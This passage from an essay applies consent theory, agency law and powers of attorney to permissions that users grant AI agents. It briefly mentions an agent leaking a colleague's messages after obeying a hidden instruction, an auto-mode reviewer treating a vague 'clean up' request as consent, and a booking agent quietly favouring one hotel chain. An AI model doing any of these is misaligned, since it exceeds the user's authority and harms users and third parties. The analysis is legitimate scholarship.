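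Manson and O'Neill (2007), in *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics*, argue that consent can't be fully specific or fully explicit, and that more specific consent isn't always ethically better. They treat consent as a way of waiving rights, obligations or prohibitions within controlled limits. Normally it would be wrong for anyone else to spend the user's money. Her rail permission waives that objection only for train tickets up to $200. On this view, she doesn't need to have a specific ticket in mind, as long as she knows which objection she is waiving.

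The waiver account also helps explain why a user who grants access to a tool hasn't necessarily agreed to everything the agent does with it. If she lets the agent use her mail tool, she waives her objection to it sending messages for her, but she doesn't obviously waive her separate objection to strangers seeing her invoices, even when a single tool call sends the message and reveals the invoices.

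Sheehan and colleagues defend broad consent on similar grounds. They call the assumption that only specific consent can be valid "the fallacy of specific consent". People who marry commit themselves to an uncertain future, and nobody concludes that they haven't really agreed. Sheehan and colleagues also distinguish respecting a person's autonomy from promoting it. A biobank can respect a donor's autonomy by letting her accept or refuse its terms, even if it doesn't give her as many choices as possible.

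*Ethics and biobanks* says that people must be given all the information relevant to their choice. If many studies carry similar risks and benefits, a general description of them may be enough. Permission to buy rail tickets up to a set price meets this standard fairly well, because the user knows the most that any unforeseen ticket could cost.

### The case that it isn't

Caulfield and Árnason hold that consent is invalid unless it rests on specific information, an objection that *Ethics and biobanks* tries to answer. Pistilli and Trevelin (2025), in *Can AI be Consentful?*, raise a related concern about people whose personal data goes into generative AI. They argue that ordinary consent has a specific purpose, a clear scope, identifiable responsible parties, a time limit and a meaningful way to withdraw, and that AI systems weaken all of these, leaving a "consent gap". In one of their examples,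 a voice actor agrees to the use of his recordings for audiobooks, but the resulting model could also imitate him giving financial advice or delivering hate speech.

They divide the gap into three problems, which apply to agents to different degrees.

- The scope problem is that nobody can foresee everything a system might produce from the data. This applies strongly to a user who lets her agent run any command, since she is in much the same position as the voice actor.
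- The temporality problem is that a person can't easily withdraw data from a trained model. An agent's user is better off, because she can at least stop future actions. But Pistilli and Trevelin also describe "consent decay", in which later uses drift away from the original agreement, and a permission that continues after a change of model can decay in this way.
- The autonomy trap is that consenting now can reduce a person's choices later. For example, someone's financial data may feed a lending system that then restricts her credit. This seems less important for agents. A non-refundable ticket limits the user's later choices, but so does one she buys herself.

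*From Hippocrates to AI* (2025), a short Hugging Face community article, suggests both biobank remedies, tiered and dynamic consent, for AI's use of personal data. The tiers would depend on how far a system transforms the data, and dynamic consent would evolve as AI gains new capabilities. The article doesn't work out either proposal in detail.

Both sides think consent requires understanding, but they disagree about whether the person must understand the particular act or only the range of possible acts. A reasonable test for an agent's user is whether she could have roughly described the worst thing the permission allowed. Most people could do that for a capped payment, but few could for unrestricted use of a command shell.

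The user also has to have thought about the permission. *Consent, ethics and genetic biobanks* reports the argument that broad consent needs deliberation as well as information, because the donor is choosing to place herself under a governing body. Most participants in Li and colleagues' user study said they had clicked "Always Allow" just to get rid of prompts, which is hard to call deliberation. The same setting can therefore be valid consent from one user and not from another, and the software can't detect the difference.

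### What a human agent may do without asking

People gave each other open-ended instructions long before they gave them to software. In law, an agent is a person who acts for someone else, called the principal. The standard US summary of the rules for this relationship is the Restatement (Third) of Agency, which isn't a statute but which courts often follow. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) contains the official text of many of these rules.

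A human agent has "actual authority" to take an action if, when he acts, he reasonably believes that the principal wants him to take it. This belief must be based on what she has communicated to him. According to the section quoted in Open Casebook, his authority also covers acts "necessary or incidental" to her objectives, as he reasonably understands them. The casebook gives the example of someone told to repair a car's brakes. He surely doesn't need separate permission to use a half-inch socket, and he can probably order the parts, but he can't open a research laboratory to develop a better brake.

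An allow rule doesn't check whether an action still serves the user's purpose. Suppose an agent may spend up to $200 on a rail ticket to a meeting, and the host cancels the meeting before the agent has bought the ticket. The fare is $150, so the rule still permits the purchase. A human agent who had read the host's message would no longer have authority to buy the ticket, even if the user had said nothing. Under the Restatement of Agency, actual authority ends when circumstances should lead the agent to conclude that the principal would no longer agree.

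The law also has something close to tiered consent. Human agents owe their principals a duty of loyalty, so a travel agent normally can't take a secret commission from a hotel he books. The principal can consent to such conduct in advance, either for one transaction or for a specified type that could reasonably be expected in the ordinary course of the work. This consent is valid only if the agent obtains it in good faith and discloses the facts that would affect the principal's judgement, unless she already knows them or has indicated that she doesn't want to. By this standard, consent given through a permission screen that named the category but left out a commission would be invalid.

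### Approving an action afterwards

A principal can also accept an unauthorized act after it has happened, which lawyers call ratification. The act then has the same effect as if the agent had held actual authority, according to the definition quoted in the American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third Agency*.

To ratify an action, the principal needs to know what she is accepting. The Ninth Circuit's *4.7 Ratification*, a model jury instruction from a US federal appeals court, requires a "conscious and affirmative decision" made with full knowledge of the relevant events. Californian case law quoted in Justia's *CACI No. 3710. Ratification* also requires knowledge of all the material facts, and bars her from splitting a transaction to keep only the benefits. Ratification can be silent, though. Under the Louisiana Legislature's *Art. 1843. Ratification* (1984), a person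 ratifies an obligation by accepting its benefit while knowing about the obligation.

If these rules applied to an AI agent that had booked the third night without authority, the user would probably ratify the booking by reading its terms and then sleeping in the room. She couldn't keep the room and reject its cancellation fee. But she wouldn't ratify the booking by glancing at a notice that read only "Trip arranged", or by being asleep while a countdown ran out.

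Ratification determines who is bound, but it doesn't show that the user had agreed when the agent acted. DeMott, who was responsible for drafting the Restatement as its Reporter, describes the doctrine in *Ratification* as useful in practice but "somewhat ragged" in theory.

### Powers of attorney

A power of attorney is a document in which one person, the principal, authorizes someone else to act for her, often in managing her money and property. It can remain in force if she becomes unable to manage them herself, so it has to cover events that she can't foresee and may not be able to discuss. The *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* (NCCUSL, 2006) is a model law that a national conference of US lawyers wrote for states to adopt.

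Under the act, a principal can give her agent authority to do everything she could do herself. Even then, some acts need an express grant, including:

- making gifts;
- creating, changing or ending certain trusts;
- changing the beneficiary of an asset such as a pension;
- passing the agent's authority to someone else.

NCCUSL explains that these acts could use up the principal's property or change who inherits it, so nobody may infer authority for them from a general grant. In a survey with 371 responses from 44 jurisdictions, more than 70% said authority to make gifts should be stated expressly. The same list appears in Utah Code's *Authority that requires specific grant* (2024) and the Michigan Legislature's *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* (2023).

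For everything else, the agent must follow the principal's reasonable expectations, as far as he actually knows them, and otherwise act in her best interest. The document can't remove this duty, but it doesn't have to list her expectations. NCCUSL considers the freedom to respond to changing circumstances an advantage of powers of attorney.

| | Tiered permissions | Power of attorney |
|---|---|---|
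| What the principal decides in advance | A setting for each category | How broad the grant is, and which of the listed exceptions to permit |
| An act that nobody foresaw | Depends on the category or default it happens to fall under | Allowed under a general grant if it fits her known expectations or, failing that, her best interest |
| An especially risky act | Allowed if its category is allowed | Needs an express grant if it is on the list |
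| Effect of time | Continues until she changes it or it expires | Ends when its purpose is accomplished, but not merely because it is old |

This design suits open-ended work better than tiers do, because the principal doesn't have to classify every act in advance. For the work trip, the general grant might be "arrange my trip to the meeting". The exceptions could include sending identity documents, deleting anything permanently, posting in public and passing permissions to another agent. The agent would then need her express approval to send the passport scan, even if the hotel's request clearly seemed to serve the trip.

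Claude Code's auto mode already has a similar structure, with a list of block rules, but its reviewer sometimes treats a vague request such as "clean up" as consent. The express-grant rule forbids that inference for the acts on its list. Stating the rule more strictly might therefore help, although a model would still have to apply it.

The duty to follow the principal's expectations is harder to copy. It covers all the acts the list leaves out, and a court can review how a human agent carried it out and hold him liable.

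### Can software be an agent in the legal sense?

Several scholars think agency law can still help with AI. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) argues that it provides a way to decide whether an agent stayed within its authority when the principal didn't specify the exact act. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) compares implied authority with value alignment, the problem of making an AI system do what people intend when they can't fully specify it. It also argues that computer scientists have paid too little attention to loyalty, disclosure and third parties, and that this has had unintended effects in shopping agents. For example, a booking agent could stay within every price limit and still be disloyal by quietly favouring one hotel chain.

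The main objection is that software can't be an agent in this sense. The Restatement's definition requires both the principal and the agent to consent to the relationship, and a model doesn't accept a legal duty by generating "I'd be happy to help". Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) quotes the Restatement's commentary that a computer program "is not capable of acting as a principal or an agent". Kolt reports an apparent consensus on this point and uses agency law only to analyse the problems. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II* adds that AI agents can't pay damages or appear in court.

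Some critics reject even the comparison with agency law. Kolt cites Bayern's view that agency law "needlessly complicates" the legal response to unexpected actions by algorithms. Desai (2026) suggests that the comparison may arise partly because computer scientists also use the word "agent".

The objection rules out assigning duties to the software itself. Designers can still borrow the test for actual authority, and a company could accept the duties that its software can't. There is some precedent for treating a software supplier as an agent. In *Mobley*, a discrimination case over Workday's hiring software, the plaintiff argues that Workday acted as an agent of the employers who used it. Chang (2026) argues that this theory rests on the Restatement, and so doesn't depend on federal guidance that the government has since withdrawn.

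### Who bears the loss

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes how principals typically try to escape liability by arguing that there was no agency relationship or that the agent exceeded its authority. For an AI agent's user, the first argument could defeat the second. Powell writes that the Restatement treats computer programs as mere instruments of the person using them. If a court took that view of the third hotel night, the user might be bound as though she had booked it herself, because the program had the access to book it, regardless of what she had asked for.

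*AI Entities as AI Agents* (2021) favors treating AI systems like employees, whose employer is liable for harm they cause in the course of their work, over treating them as products, animals or electronic persons. This would give victims someone to sue, but courts would still have to decide whether the "employer" is the user who gave the task or the company that built and updates the agent. The company seems the better candidate when the harm comes from a fault the user could not have found.

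Other routes to liability, such as the product liability, contracts and statutes that Frankfurt Kurnit lists, don't depend on agency. In the EU, as Jenkins and colleagues explain, the revised Product Liability Directive clarifies that software, including AI, can count as a product for no-fault liability, so an injured person doesn't have to prove negligence. But an agent that makes a foolish purchase within its limits may not be defective, and a lost hotel deposit may not be damage that product liability law covers.

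*Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) describes the use of principal-agent frameworks for AI as still at an early stage. It is unsettled who pays for the loss when an agent does something its access allows but that falls outside the task, and how far a company's terms of service can shift that loss to the user.

### What a user's permission means for other people

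The hotel needs to know whether the booking is binding. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, an unauthorized act can bind a principal if the other party reasonably believed the agent had authority and that belief came from something the principal said or did. The agent's apparent authority doesn't automatically end when its actual authority does. If this doctrine extended to AI agents, a user who had introduced her agent to the hotel and later revoked its permissions might still be bound by a new booking, unless the hotel had reason to know she had revoked them.

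The Uniform Power of Attorney Act goes further to protect people who deal with human agents. They don't have to investigate the agent, but in return they must generally accept a power of attorney whose signature has been formally acknowledged. The credentials South and colleagues propose would let a hotel rely less on appearances, but the hotel still couldn't tell whether the user wanted the booking.

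The user's permission means much less for people who aren't part of the transaction. On the waiver account, she can set aside only her own objections. Even if she lets the agent read her inbox, she can't waive her colleague's objection to it forwarding his private messages. Pistilli and Trevelin describe voice assistant users who had agreed to recordings for service improvement and learned years later that human contractors were reviewing the recordings. These included intimate conversations captured by accident, and some of the people in them may never have agreed to anything.

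Her instructions also wouldn't necessarily protect her from a claim by someone the agent had harmed. An employer can be liable for an employee's wrongful act within the scope of the job, even without having approved it. The Restatement excludes independent conduct that the employee doesn't intend to serve any purpose of the employer. That exception is hard to apply to an agent that leaks the colleague's messages after reading a hidden instruction. The leak serves no purpose of the user's, but it is doubtful that the software has intentions in the sense the rule requires.

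Some of these problems are avoidable in practice. If the hotel wants the colleague's phone number, for example, the agent already has his email address and can ask him.
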